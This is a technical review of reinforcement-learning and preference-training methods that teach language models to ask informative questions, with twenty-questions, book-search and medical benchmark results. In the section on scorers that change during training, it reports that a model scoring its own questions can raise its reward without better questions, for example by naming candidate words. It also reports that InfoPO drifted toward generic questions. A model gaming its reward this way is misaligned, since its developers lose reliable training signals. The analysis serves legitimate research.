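On the BigBench set of 29 targets, which included "apple", "giganotosaurus", "jealousy" and "representative democracy", the success rate rose from 17.2% to 31.0% while the average EIG fell. The rise in success means nine wins instead of five, which could easily be chance. The fall in EIG is also hard to interpret, because each model's average covers only the games it won, so the two averages cover different sets of games. The fall came from the abstract targets, where the average went from 0.29 to 0.24 bits and successful games became longer. On concrete targets, the average rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.34 bits.

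The two measures can still diverge, because a question about a feature can gain more information than a guess, while only naming the target wins the game. A player that named the entries in order would reach the target within 20 questions in 20 of 29 games, or 69%, more than twice the trained model's success rate. But naming one entry out of 29 gains only 0.22 bits, and the player's questions would average about 0.27 bits in the games it won, almost the same as the trained model's 0.28 and lower than the untrained model's 0.31.

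The trained model played partly in this way. In an example with an emotion as the target, it asked questions that narrowed the list to the emotions and then named them one by one. This is a sensible finish when many questions remain, even though each guess lowers the average.

With eight objects, naming them in order wins every game in 4.5 questions on average. The trained model won 61% to 72% of the time, taking more than five questions when it did. Something other than weak questions must have caused the losses, probably the same trouble keeping track that ChatGPT had. EIG rewards a question for what an ideal player would learn from it, so it does little to correct a player that forgets the answer. On celebrities, where EIG rose the most, the trained model won only one more game than the untrained one.

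Informative questions tend to shorten games. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues studied 858 games in which the questioner had no list of candidates and could ask anything. A one-standard-deviation increase in information gain was associated with a 43% reduction in expected game length. This agrees with the shorter games on the four larger sets, but shorter games don't necessarily mean a higher chance of winning.

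A question with zero EIG may still be useful. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (2023) found that people playing a similar game with pictures asked uninformative questions at particular points, and suggested that these questions helped them succeed in complicated scenes. Adults also often ask a confirming question before a final guess. The labels in the DPO pairs are computed as if every answer were correct, so a question that checks an earlier answer scores zero.

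### The limits of the method

Mazzaccara and colleagues call the work exploratory and list several limits. The questioner gets a complete list of possibilities, which a chatbot talking to a user almost never has. The calculation treats all objects as equally likely, but a language model rates some as more plausible than others, which affects its questions. All answers are yes or no, which doesn't always fit, for example when the target is a dinosaur and the question is "Is it living?"

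They also recognize that the score of every follow-up question assumes the model has correctly ruled out the excluded objects. The ChatGPT results suggest that this assumption often fails. If the model has forgotten that the target isn't a bird, a question that splits the four remaining mammals evenly is less useful to the model than its score indicates.

The experiments covered one small model and one training method. In a follow-up paper, *Boosting Questions' Effectiveness in Medical Interviews*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) report that a DPO-trained model also had higher success rates in medical interviews, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond guessing games.

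### Letting a search engine judge the questions

*CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoided several of these assumptions by judging each question by its effect on a separate search program, called a retriever. It used posts in which people described a book they half remembered and asked for help finding it. The retriever ranked 1,877 books by how well they matched a description.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote candidate questions for 156 of these posts, and a simulated user that had been told the right book gave deliberately vague answers. A question went into the training set if its answer put the right book in the retriever's top ten or moved it up by ten places. The researchers then fine-tuned Flan-T5-base, a much smaller model, to produce such questions from the conversation and the retriever's current top candidates. This criterion is a form of realized gain, but it doesn't count an answer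 that the retriever can't use.

In tests on another 628 posts, the trained model, CLARINET, asked nine questions, after which the right book ranked first 58.5% of the time. Choosing each question by EIG during the conversation gave 48.9%, picking one of GPT-3.5's candidates at random gave 42.2%, and favouring questions likely to change the ranking the most gave 50.0%. This last method did slightly better than CLARINET on a looser measure, whether the right book had ranked first at any point, with 77.7% compared with 76.4%.

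This is weak evidence against EIG itself, because Chi and colleagues estimated EIG from the answers that an untrained Flan-T5-base predicted for each candidate book. How the system used the answers mattered about as much as which questions it asked. With random questions, updating the book probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each answer gave 27.4%. Rewriting the whole conversation as a new search query raised this to 42.2%, apparently because one vague or wrong answer could distort the Bayesian probabilities for the rest of the conversation.

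Unlike Llama 2, CLARINET improved through plain fine-tuning on good questions. One possible reason is that its training conversations came from runs in which each question was picked at random from the candidates, so the model also saw what to ask after a mediocre question. Its examples also included questions that greatly improved the correct book's rank without bringing it near the top. Leaving these out lowered the success rate from 58.5% to 54.6%.

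The drawback of using a retriever as the judge is that the model learns questions suited to one search program and one kind of search. Chi and colleagues also tested the model only with simulated users, who may describe a half-remembered book quite differently from the people who wrote the original posts.

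## Reinforcement learning scored by the model's own beliefs: ΔBelief-RL and ASIG

Mazzaccara and colleagues made all their DPO pairs before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model plays new games throughout training and learns from the questions it asks in them. The simplest reward is a point for winning, but if every game in a GRPO group ends in a loss, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from that group.

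Since late 2025, several research groups have scored each question with the probabilities of the model they are training. This requires no separate scorer, such as the search program behind CLARINET. Each training update to the model also changes the scorer.

### Rewarding a rise in the model's belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward a question when its answer makes the model more confident in the right answer. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, uses twenty questions as the training game. After each answer, the training program prompts the model with "Is the secret" followed by the target word, and records the probability the model gives to that word. If b_t is the probability at turn t, the score is

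ΔBelief_t = log b_t − log b_{t−1}

This is realized information gain. The questioner never sees the target, which the program uses only for scoring.

Auzina and colleagues first checked that the score tracks progress. They showed two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, games played by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The small models' belief in the target rose during the games, and rose faster in those DeepSeek won. In another test, the program sampled eight questions at every turn, simulated the answer to each and kept the one with the largest ΔBelief. This raised the success rate for all three model sizes tested. Part of that rise is an artefact, because the program has access to the target and so will also pick out any lucky guess among the eight.

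For training, they used 1,000 secret words, with another 433 for the final test, and did not give the questioner a list of possibilities. Qwen3-14B played the simulated user. The small models first learned from 8,918 example questions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before this, the 1.7B model won no test games and the 4B model won 5%. Reinforcement learning then gave each question the reward

r_t = win bonus + 0.1 × max(ΔBelief_t, 0) − penalties

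Every question in a won game gets the win bonus of 2. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. GRPO compares the reward of each question with the rewards at the same turn in 15 other games about the same word.

In theory, the floor at zero should be unnecessary. If all answers are correct and the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the probability of the true target never falls, because the target fits every answer. In practice, ΔBelief ranged from about −22 to 24. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 24 means the target became 26 billion times more probable, far more than it takes to single out one English word. The measured "belief" therefore reflects how strongly the model's word predictions react to the text of the conversation, as well as how probable the model considers each target.

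Such extreme scores are hard to train on. Large negative values destabilized training without the floor, and training collapsed when ΔBelief had a weight of 0.5 or more instead of 0.1. Even at 0.1, a ΔBelief of 24 adds 2.4 to a question's reward, more than the bonus for winning.

The table shows the share of test games won, averaged over eight attempts per word. StarPO is an existing method that gives one score to the whole game, based mainly on whether the model won.

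| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| StarPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 35.7% for the 4B model. DeepSeek-V3.2 won 14.4% of the games and Qwen3-235B won 8.8%, but neither was trained on this game. StarPO is a more useful comparison because it started from the same fine-tuned models and also penalized long games. Unlike StarPO, ΔBelief-RL uses beliefs and scores each turn separately, so the gap of 8 to 9 points reflects both changes together.

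The trained models also repeated themselves less and finished sooner. When the researchers allowed 50 questions instead of 20, the 4B model's lead over StarPO grew to 26 points. When they replaced the simulated user, the 4B model's success rate was 37.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 31.2% with Qwen3-235B, so it had not simply learned the habits of one answerer.

The 4B model still played far from efficiently. In one game, the secret word was "honeycrisp", a variety of apple. The model learned from its tenth question that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange, but it used five of its next six questions on bananas, grapes, cherries and other fruits that this answer had ruled out. It won by asking whether the fruit was a honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple, because the answering model accepted three guesses in one question.

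### Customer service and personal preferences

Auzina and colleagues tested the models on other tasks without further training. In a customer service task, the model had to find out what was wrong with a product and suggest a solution. ΔBelief-RL beat StarPO by 5 points with the 1.7B model and 11 points with the 4B model. In a murder mystery with five suspects, it led by 24.5 and 28.5 points.

One customer's car vibrated when idling because of a worn engine mount. The 4B model trained with ΔBelief-RL established that the vibration came from the engine, then asked about the oil, spark plugs, fuel system, air filter and transmission, and reached the engine mount with its tenth question. The StarPO model ran out of questions while trying to identify the make of the car. The simulated customer said it was a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again and then a Toyota Camry.

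The personalisation test measured whether a model could learn about a user's background and preferences by asking questions and then give a suitable answer. ΔBelief-RL scored up to 15% higher than existing methods on a scale from 1 to 10. This result is encouraging because a conversation about preferences has no secret word. Training directly on such conversations would be harder. Auzina and colleagues note that their reward needs a known right answer, and that rewarding belief in a single reference answer could make responses less varied when several answers are acceptable.

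### Scoring the expected gain

A reward based on realized gain also favors lucky guesses, such as a first guess that happens to name the target. Hartmann and colleagues object that a change in a single probability may not reflect a gain in information. Their method, ASIG (Amortised Sequential Information Gathering), rewards EIG instead.

The estimate follows BED-LLM's steps. The model in training lists possible targets and supplies the probability of a "yes" for up to 15 of them. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, is given the real target and answers the questions.

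Each round of training begins with complete games about 100 targets, which supply positions from different stages of play. From a given position, the model plays eight short continuations of up to three questions each. The EIG counts only for the first question, while the outcome reward covers all three:

R = EIG of question 1 + (r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃) / 2.71

Here r is 5 for a question that names the target and −1 for any other question, and dividing by 2.71 keeps the outcome part on a similar scale whatever the number of questions. Naming the target with the first question earns an outcome score of 1.85, with the second 1.29, and with the third 0.79. Three misses earn −1.

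Near the start of a game, usually none of the eight continuations reaches the target. They all get −1 for the outcome, so the EIG alone determines which questions the model learns from. Near the end, some continuations find the target. The difference between finding and missing it is at least 1.79 points, which outweighs any difference in EIG because the EIG adds at most 1 point.

### Learning to guess before learning to ask

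Hartmann and colleagues argue that designing an informative question and recognizing when one knows enough to act are "two distinct skills", so the reward has two parts. EIG measures the quality of a question but not whether the model eventually uses the information to win.

The untrained model was especially weak at acting on what it knew, because it rarely named a specific target. An EIG reward alone would not have fixed this, because naming one of 15 equally likely candidates gains 0.35 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The outcome reward does favour guesses, but GRPO can only reinforce behaviour the model already shows sometimes. If none of the eight continuations includes a guess, they all receive the same outcome score.

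The researchers therefore switched the EIG reward off for the first 20 of 40 training epochs. During those epochs, the model could improve its reward only by finding the target sooner, so it made specific guesses more often. The researchers then turned the EIG reward on at full weight. At the end of training, the 7B model (7 billion parameters) made specific guesses more often and earlier than before, while the 14B model guessed about as often as it had without training.

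### Results at 7B and 14B

Training used 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as fruit, professions and rivers. The test used 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories absent from training. The table shows the percentage of targets identified within 20 questions, averaged over five runs.

| Questioner | Category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
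| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

ASIG more than doubled the success rate of the 7B model in both categories. The 14B model gained only 4.2 and 1.8 points, about as much as the variation between runs. Compared with BED-LLM, ASIG did better on animals and worse on plants, and it was 25 to 36 times faster per game.

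The accuracy comparison makes ASIG look better than it is if the researchers' version of BED-LLM was weaker than the original. On the same 100 animals, Choudhury and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B from 8% to 63% with BED-LLM. In the ASIG study, BED-LLM raised a Qwen model of similar size and almost the same starting accuracy to only 19.2%. The two studies used different models and answerers, which could also explain the gap.

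A game in which the answer was a honey bee shows how training could improve the 14B model's questions. The untrained model learned that the animal lived on land, lived in groups and ate plants. It then used its remaining questions to ask about deer, pigs, camels and other mammals, without asking whether the animal was a mammal. The trained model asked that first, later established that the animal could fly, and named the honey bee with its eleventh question.

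It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from EIG. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. Since the 7B model mainly learned to guess more, most of the improvement may come from the outcome reward. The evidence that rewarding information helps is better for ΔBelief-RL, because its researchers compared it with training on wins.

### MediQ

Hartmann and colleagues also tested both models on MediQ, a benchmark that simulates a medical consultation in which the model plays a doctor who must answer a multiple-choice question about a patient. Qwen2.5-72B plays the patient and replies from a medical record. At every turn, a separate step in the doctor's program decides whether the doctor has enough information to answer or should ask a follow-up question, so MediQ tests both asking good questions and knowing when to stop.

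In the results below, voluntary accuracy is measured only on cases where the model chose to answer. Overconfidence means committing to a wrong answer, and underconfidence means continuing to ask questions when the model already had enough information to answer correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Voluntary accuracy | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B untrained | 46.7% | 50.1% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
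| 7B with ASIG | 47.6% | 51.8% | 33.4% | 11.7% |
| 14B untrained | 54.1% | 64.6% | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| 14B with ASIG | 54.2% | 63.0% | 22.2% | 16.4% |

The trained 7B model gave fewer wrong answers, which Hartmann and colleagues interpret as better judgement about when to answer. But it also kept asking unnecessarily in more cases, so part of the change may be a general tendency to ask more. That would be surprising, because the same training had made the model guess sooner in the game. Overall accuracy rose by less than one point.

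At 14B, accuracy hardly changed, voluntary accuracy fell by 1.6 points and overconfidence rose by 1.5. The researchers suggest that training had less to change because the larger model was already capable. The 14B model asked slightly better questions in the game but did not get better at deciding when to stop in the consultation.

### Search agents and tasks without a secret word

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), had used a reward similar to ΔBelief a few months earlier to train models that question a web search engine rather than a person. After each search, the program inserts the sentence "Now there's enough information to answer" and the known right answer, and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. The reward is the change in log probability, averaged over the words and word fragments of the answer.

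Unlike ΔBelief-RL, IGPO allows negative scores, so a search that misleads the model loses points. Each search also gets credit for the gains from later searches and for the final answer, so a search that is useful only because it leads to a better one can still earn a reward.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of factual questions and scored the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100. Training with GRPO on the final answer alone gave an average of 51.9, training on information gain alone gave 53.5, and combining the two gave 60.2. With a 3B model, the three scores were 32.3, 34.6 and 48.9. The smaller model's improvement was larger, probably because its attempts more often all failed, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

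*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses information gain, the rise in the probability of the right answer, to decide which partial searches in a tree to continue, so that less of the training effort goes into unpromising attempts.

All these rewards need the right answer as text. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by measuring how much a reply affects what the model does next. Suppose the model asks a traveller for the departure date and then searches for flights on that date. The program calculates how probable that search was given the reply, and how probable it would have been if the reply had read "No information found." The reward for the question is the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over the length of the next action.

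InfoPO also rewards success on the whole task. It gives the information reward the most weight when all attempts in a group have the same outcome, and less as the outcomes diverge. GRPO on outcomes alone would learn nothing from a group whose attempts all have the same outcome. Early in training, all five attempts had the same outcome in 31% to 42% of groups on two of the three benchmarks, and in 76% to 81% of groups on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of long customer service conversations.

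On ColBench, where a model and a simulated user work out the requirements for a program, InfoPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's task completion rate from 14.0% to 42.6%. The best other training method reached 35.2%. On τ²-Bench, InfoPO led the best other method by only about one point in each of the three domains. Kong and colleagues also report an average over all benchmarks of 0.455, against 0.410 for the best other method, but this average is hard to interpret because it combines success rates with a task with scores above 1.

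Kong and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this reward. A model that must identify which of M equally likely goals the user has can't reach a given success rate unless the replies influence its actions by a minimum amount. For eight goals and 90% success, that minimum is 2.25 bits. The bound doesn't show that this much information is enough, since a reply can change the model's next action and still be irrelevant or misleading. The proof also compares each reply with the average over all possible replies, whereas the program compares it with the fixed placeholder text.

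InfoPO's experiments show the same gap between influence and usefulness. When the researchers removed the reward for success, the average for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267. Qwen3-4B ended at 0.319, slightly below its score of 0.326 before training. IGPO held up much better on information gain alone. The tasks differ, but a likely reason is that IGPO ties its reward to the right answer, while InfoPO rewards any reply that changes the model's behaviour.

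### Realized or expected gain

The four main methods differ in what their scores require.

| Method | What raises the score | What the score requires | Extra computation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | The target becomes more probable | The right answer | One probability per turn |
| IGPO | The answer becomes more probable | The right answer | Under 0.02% more time per step |
| ASIG | The question splits the candidates | A list of candidates | A new list and up to 15 answer probabilities per question |
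| InfoPO | The reply changes the next action | Only the conversation | About 1.6 times the training time |

EIG gives a steadier score for each question because it doesn't depend on which object is the target. Realized gain matches EIG only on average, so the model needs more games to learn as much.

The floor in ΔBelief-RL can also distort that average. The answer to "Is it cute?" reveals nothing about the animal, but a "yes" might make the model slightly more confident in the target and a "no" slightly less. These rises and falls would roughly cancel out, but the floor removes the falls, so a useless question gets a small reward on average. IGPO avoids this because its gains add up to the total change in log probability from the start of the conversation to the end.

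Realized gain has the advantage of depending on the true target. If the target isn't on the model's list, ASIG still gives full reward to a question that divides the wrong candidates evenly, while ΔBelief-RL rewards a question only if the target becomes more probable. This matters most for small models, whose lists are likely to be poor. ASIG's outcome reward corrects the problem only when one of the continuations finds the target.

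### When the scorer changes during training

Auzina and colleagues have a good reason to score questions by the model's own beliefs. A question can be useful to one model and worthless to another that already knows the answer, so an outside judge that knows more than the questioner may reward the wrong questions.

The drawback is that the same weights write the questions and supply the score. As training changes them, an identical question in an identical conversation can earn a different reward a few hundred steps later, and the reward can rise without the questions improving. For example, if training makes the model's word predictions change more sharply after every answer, ΔBelief goes up even if the questions stay the same. In ASIG, the model could come to list fewer kinds of candidates, which are easier to split evenly. Its answer probabilities could also move towards 0 and 1, which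 would shrink the term that keeps EIG from rewarding questions with unpredictable answers. By the time ASIG introduces the EIG reward, 20 epochs of training on outcomes have already changed the model that computes it.

IGPO and *A²TGPO* (2026), a later method for training agents, treat the score as a fixed number during each update, a technique known as stop-gradient. This prevents training from directly adjusting the model's probabilities to raise the reward, but an update that changes the questions still changes the probabilities as a side effect.

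The wording of a question can also raise the score. Language models tend to repeat words already in the conversation, so mentioning the target or something close to it may make the target more probable whatever the answer is. Models trained with ΔBelief-RL often added examples to their questions, as in "a type of fruit, such as apple, banana, orange, or grape". In the published games about cities and cars, models trained by other methods did this less often. The models may have learned to add examples because doing so raises the reward, though the examples may also help the answerer understand the question.

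The evidence on drift is indirect. With the 4B model, belief in the target rose faster during a game after ΔBelief-RL than before, which could reflect better questions, beliefs that rise more easily, or both. With the 1.7B model, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 24.8% without a visible change in how fast belief grew. Auzina and colleagues also tried a version of the reward that used a slowly updated copy of the model as a reference, a common way to limit drift. Training went noticeably worse, but this version also kept the large negative scores that the floor removes, so the test can't separate the effect of the reference copy from the effect of those scores.

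InfoPO is the clearest example of a reward leading a model away from its task. When Kong and colleagues kept the weight on the information reward constant instead of reducing the weight as outcomes diverged, the model asked many more generic open-ended questions and had longer conversations. They call this late-stage "objective drift". With the adjustable weight, 58.8% of the turns with the highest information rewards were targeted clarifications and 12.4% were generic questions.

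This doesn't invalidate the measured improvements, because a separate model judged whether the questioner had won, and the reward for winning tied training to that result. Experiments with CIGAsk, another training method, tested the more direct remedy of having a frozen copy of the model do the scoring.

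## Reinforcement learning scored by an outside model: AR-BED

ΔBelief-RL and ASIG take their scores from the model being trained, so the scores change as the model does. AR-BED (Amortized Reasoning for Bayesian Experimental Design), by Kriz and colleagues, uses a scorer that stays the same throughout training. It computes EIG over a fixed list of 200 animals, using answer probabilities from GPT-5, a much larger model than the questioner. Once trained, the questioner needs neither the list nor GPT-5 to choose a question.

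The difference shows in the formula for a training step. If R is the score of a series of questions and p is the probability that the model asks them, the step that raises the average score fastest is

average of (R × ∇ log p) + average of ∇R

where ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in each of the model's weights. The first part makes high-scoring questions more probable. The second raises the score of questions the model already asks, by changing the beliefs behind the score. With a separate scorer the second part is zero, and the same question at the same point in a game always gets the same score. IGPO's stop-gradient also leaves out the second part, but its scores still drift from one update to the next.

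### Learning to design experiments in advance

AR-BED adapts a method for experiments in which researchers choose each measurement based on earlier results. Traditionally, a program updated the posterior after every result and then searched for the best next measurement, which could take minutes. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, moved this computation into training. Their network, DAD, takes the measurements and results so far as input and outputs the next measurement. Training uses simulated experiments to increase the information gain of the whole experiment rather than of each step separately.

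The exact total is too expensive to compute, so DAD maximizes a lower bound on it, the average over many simulations of

log [ p(results | θ₀) / mean of p(results | θ) over θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_L ]

Here θ₀ is the true value that produced the simulated results, and θ₁ to θ_L are alternatives drawn at random from the prior. Together they form the contrastive set. The bound is high when θ₀ explains the results much better than the alternatives do. The ratio can't exceed L + 1, so with a set of eight the bound is at most 3 bits, the starting uncertainty in the eight-object game. A small set therefore understates the gain of a long experiment.

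To improve the network, DAD works out how a small change in each measurement would change the bound. That is possible for a position or a dose, but nobody can change an English question by a small amount. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the restriction, because reinforcement learning needs only a score for each choice. Their reward for step t comes to

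r_t = log p(y_t | θ₀, x_t) − log p̄(y_t)

The first term is the log probability of the actual result if the truth is θ₀. In the second, p̄ is the average probability of that result over the whole contrastive set, with more weight on members that fit the earlier results well. A measurement earns a high reward when its result was likely under the truth but unlikely under the alternatives. Suppose the hidden object in the eight-object game is a vase, and the answer to "Is it the teapot?" is no. The first term is log₂ 1 = 0 and p̄ is 7/8, so the reward is 0.19 bits, which equals the fall in entropy.

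The rewards of all the steps add up exactly to the logarithm inside DAD's bound, but giving a reward after each step helped training. In one test, the task was to locate two hidden signal sources by measuring the signal at 30 points. Blau and colleagues estimated a total information gain of 11.7 with the step-by-step reward and 9.8 when the whole reward came after the last measurement. DAD reached 11.0 and a myopic method 7.8. In a second problem, about how people compare baskets of goods, the myopic method took 147 seconds to choose a pair of baskets, while the trained policy took about a millisecond.

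Looking ahead gave no clear advantage in a third problem, estimating how fast a predator catches its prey. The trained policy gained 4.46 and the best myopic method 4.52, a difference within the margin of error. Blau and colleagues suggest that the best myopic plan may already be close to optimal there, or that their network may have summarized the earlier results less accurately than an explicit posterior.

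*JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by training the network that chooses the measurements together with the one that estimates the unknown quantities. The two older methods are still standard baselines, for example in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026).

### How AR-BED scores a question

In a laboratory problem, a formula gives the probability of each result. No formula gives the probability that someone will answer "yes" to "Is it cute?" about a wombat, so GPT-5 estimates the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for every animal on the list. The reward for question x is

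r = Σ b(θ) Σ p(y | θ, x) [ log p(y | θ, x) − log p̄(y) ]

The outer sum runs over the animals θ and the inner sum over the three answers y. The weight b(θ) is the belief that θ is the target, given the game so far. It starts at 1/200 for every animal. After each answer, the program updates the weights by Bayes' theorem, using GPT-5's probabilities. The bracket compares the probability of an answer for one animal with p̄(y), the average over all animals weighted by b(θ). If a question would get the same answer for every animal, the bracket is zero.

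Suppose an otter, a horse and an eagle are the only animals left and are equally likely. "Is it a mammal?" then scores 0.92 bits. Now suppose the player first asked whether the animal lives in water and got a "no". GPT-5 assigns that answer a probability of 20% for an otter and 100% for the other two. The otter's probability therefore falls to 9%, and the horse's and the eagle's rise to 45% each. The probability of a mammal is now 55%, close to an even split, so the same question scores 0.99 bits.

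The formula does not use the hidden animal. Given this list and GPT-5's probabilities, it computes the EIG exactly, whereas ASIG and BED-LLM estimate it from a sample of guesses. As in CA-BED, the program can store and reuse the answer probabilities.

The questioner is Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model from Google. It writes out its reasoning, then asks one question. The starting positions come from 250 games played by GPT-5, covering 100 of the 200 animals. Kriz and colleagues took up to five positions from each game, 1,200 in all. The questioner makes eight attempts from each position, and GRPO reinforces both the reasoning and the question in the better attempts. Training lasted 250 steps and included no penalty for straying from the starting model.

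This reward does not depend on winning. When two animals remain, naming one of them gains one bit, as much as any other yes-or-no question can. Once the belief has settled on one animal, every question scores close to zero, so training does not encourage the model to name it. The ASIG team added a reward for naming the target because their untrained questioner rarely guessed. Gemma apparently guesses often enough without such a reward.

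The list affects the scores in ways that have little to do with question quality. It includes the honey bee under two spellings and has 12 tiger entries, including the Siberian tiger and the Amur tiger, which are the same animal. As an opening question, "Is it a tiger?" therefore scores 0.33 bits, about seven times as much as guessing an animal with a single entry.

Auzina and colleagues' objection to outside judges also applies here. A question about chewing the cud can score well because GPT-5 can identify the animals that do it, even if Gemma can't.

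### Comparisons with the untrained model, BED-LLM and ASIG

Each model played 150 games in each of four categories: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. The test animals came from the list of 200, excluding the 100 training targets. AR-BED solved 43.3% of the animal games and 40.7% of the plant games within 20 questions, but only 17.3% of the celebrity games. The 150 games consist of three rounds with the same trained model, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

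Letting the untrained Gemma reason before each question lowered its success rate in all four categories. The drop may be partly technical, because a game with an invalid output counts as a loss, and longer outputs give the model more chances to produce one. But reasoning also raised the average information per question in only one category, countries. Choudhury and colleagues had also seen reasoning hurt some of their models.

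A second version of Gemma was trained on the same scores but without reasoning. It improved on animals, celebrities and countries, but did worse than the untrained model on plants. The version that learned to reason had the highest success rate in every category, and asked the most informative questions in every category except celebrities. Kriz and colleagues conclude that training the reasoning produces a more general skill. The plants result supports this, but each version was trained only once, so the evidence for ranking the methods by how well they generalize is weak.

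BED-LLM, which calculates EIG during play, did only slightly better than the untrained model with reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the untrained model without reasoning. Hartmann and colleagues also got much less benefit from BED-LLM than its original study reported. A weaker version of the method may explain both results.

ASIG did no better than the untrained model when neither reasoned. It improved substantially when allowed to reason during play, although its training had not included reasoning. It then matched AR-BED on celebrities but trailed it in the other three categories. ASIG also trained more slowly than AR-BED, at 136.3 seconds per step versus 47.3, because it has to generate and check a new list of candidates for each position. Over 250 steps, that is 9.5 hours versus 3.3, not counting the games that GPT-5 played beforehand.

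The comparison doesn't test ASIG as Hartmann and colleagues designed it, because Kriz and colleagues left out its reward for winning to isolate the effect of the EIG reward. ASIG's failure to improve may therefore only confirm that it needs both rewards. Training on outcomes would probably have helped AR-BED as well.

The versions trained without reasoning are more useful for judging the scorers alone, since both learned from EIG only. The one trained on GPT-5's scores improved on animals, while the one trained on its own scores did not. This favours the outside scorer, though the test animals were all on GPT-5's list.

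### Expected and realized reward

The researchers also trained a version on realized gain. It used the step reward of Blau and colleagues, with the same list and starting positions, and GPT-5's probabilities. The table shows this version and two others with different lists. Bits per question are averages over the animal games, converted from nats.

| Reward | List used for scoring | Animals solved | Bits per question |
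|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 200 animals | 43.3% | 0.48 |
| Realized gain | 200 animals | 34.0% | 0.42 |
| Expected gain | 100 animals | 41.3% | 0.48 |
| Expected gain | 100 mammals | 16.7% | 0.35 |

Expected gain also gave better results on plants and countries. On celebrities, the version trained on realized gain did better, solving 23.3% of games compared with 17.3%. With 150 games per version in each category, the gap on animals is about 1.7 times its standard error and the gap on celebrities about 1.3 times. Expected gain did better in three of the four categories, so it is probably the better reward, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

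The average number of bits per question adds less evidence than it seems to. It is a game's total information gain divided by its number of questions, and no game can gain more than log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A lost game of 20 questions therefore can't average more than 0.38 bits, and winning sooner raises the average even if the individual questions are no better.

Realized gain also rewards luck. Only two of the 200 animals, the platypus and the echidna, are egg-laying mammals, so the opening question "Is it an egg-laying mammal?" has an expected gain of only 0.08 bits. If the hidden animal is a platypus, however, the question earns 6.6 bits.

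Over many games, luck averages out. A second problem does not. The realized reward matches the EIG on average only if the training targets are a fair sample of the list, and here they were 100 of the 200 animals. Kriz and colleagues show that the average realized reward then equals

EIG over the training targets + KL(answers for the targets ‖ answers for the list)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Suppose half of the training targets live in water but only 30% of the list does. "Does it live in water?" then earns 1 bit plus a bonus of 0.13 bits, although no yes-or-no question can gain more than 1 bit. The bonus goes to questions on which the training targets differ from the list, which has nothing to do with identifying an animal. Expected gain scores the same question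 at 0.88 bits, the correct value for a 30–70 split of the list. The experiment can't separate the effect of this bias from that of luck, and Kriz and colleagues don't claim that luck is the only cause.

### When the list is wrong

Because the list is fixed in advance, the developer is responsible for what is on it. To see how much the contents matter, Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a list of 100 varied animals and another on a list of 100 mammals. Both models were told only that the category was animals. "Is it a mammal?" is one of the best opening questions in real animal games, but it scored zero for the second model because the answer was yes for everything on the list.

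The mammal-trained model solved 16.7% of the animal games, compared with 41.3% for the animal-trained model, a gap of almost five standard errors. It also did worse on plants, celebrities and countries. In a separate test on 25 mammals and 25 other animals, none seen in training, it did worse than even the untrained model on the non-mammals. More surprisingly, it also did worse than the animal-trained model on the mammals. The researchers suggest that a broader list exposes the model to more kinds of distinguishing features, some of which also help to tell mammals apart.

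The second model's training games also had only mammals as targets, so it never practised from a position in which the answers pointed to a bird or an insect. Some of the drop may come from this lack of practice rather than from the wrong scores.

The length of the list mattered less than its variety. Going from 100 to 200 animals raised success on animals by only two percentage points and left the information per question unchanged. On plants, success rose from 28.0% to 40.7%, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. The reason is unclear. The average information per question on plants rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 bits, so the longer list may have made the model better at finishing games, or the gap may reflect chance variation between the two training runs.

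### A test that reveals which tests will work

All the results so far come from a myopic version of AR-BED. The method can also score a question together with the ones that follow it:

R = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The sum covers K questions, and γ, a number below 1, gives later questions less weight. The model continues the game from each attempt, and the gains from its later questions count towards the reward for the first. With K = 1, the sum is just r₁. To save computation, the program continues each game with GPT-5's most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, so the score only approximates the true EIG over K questions.

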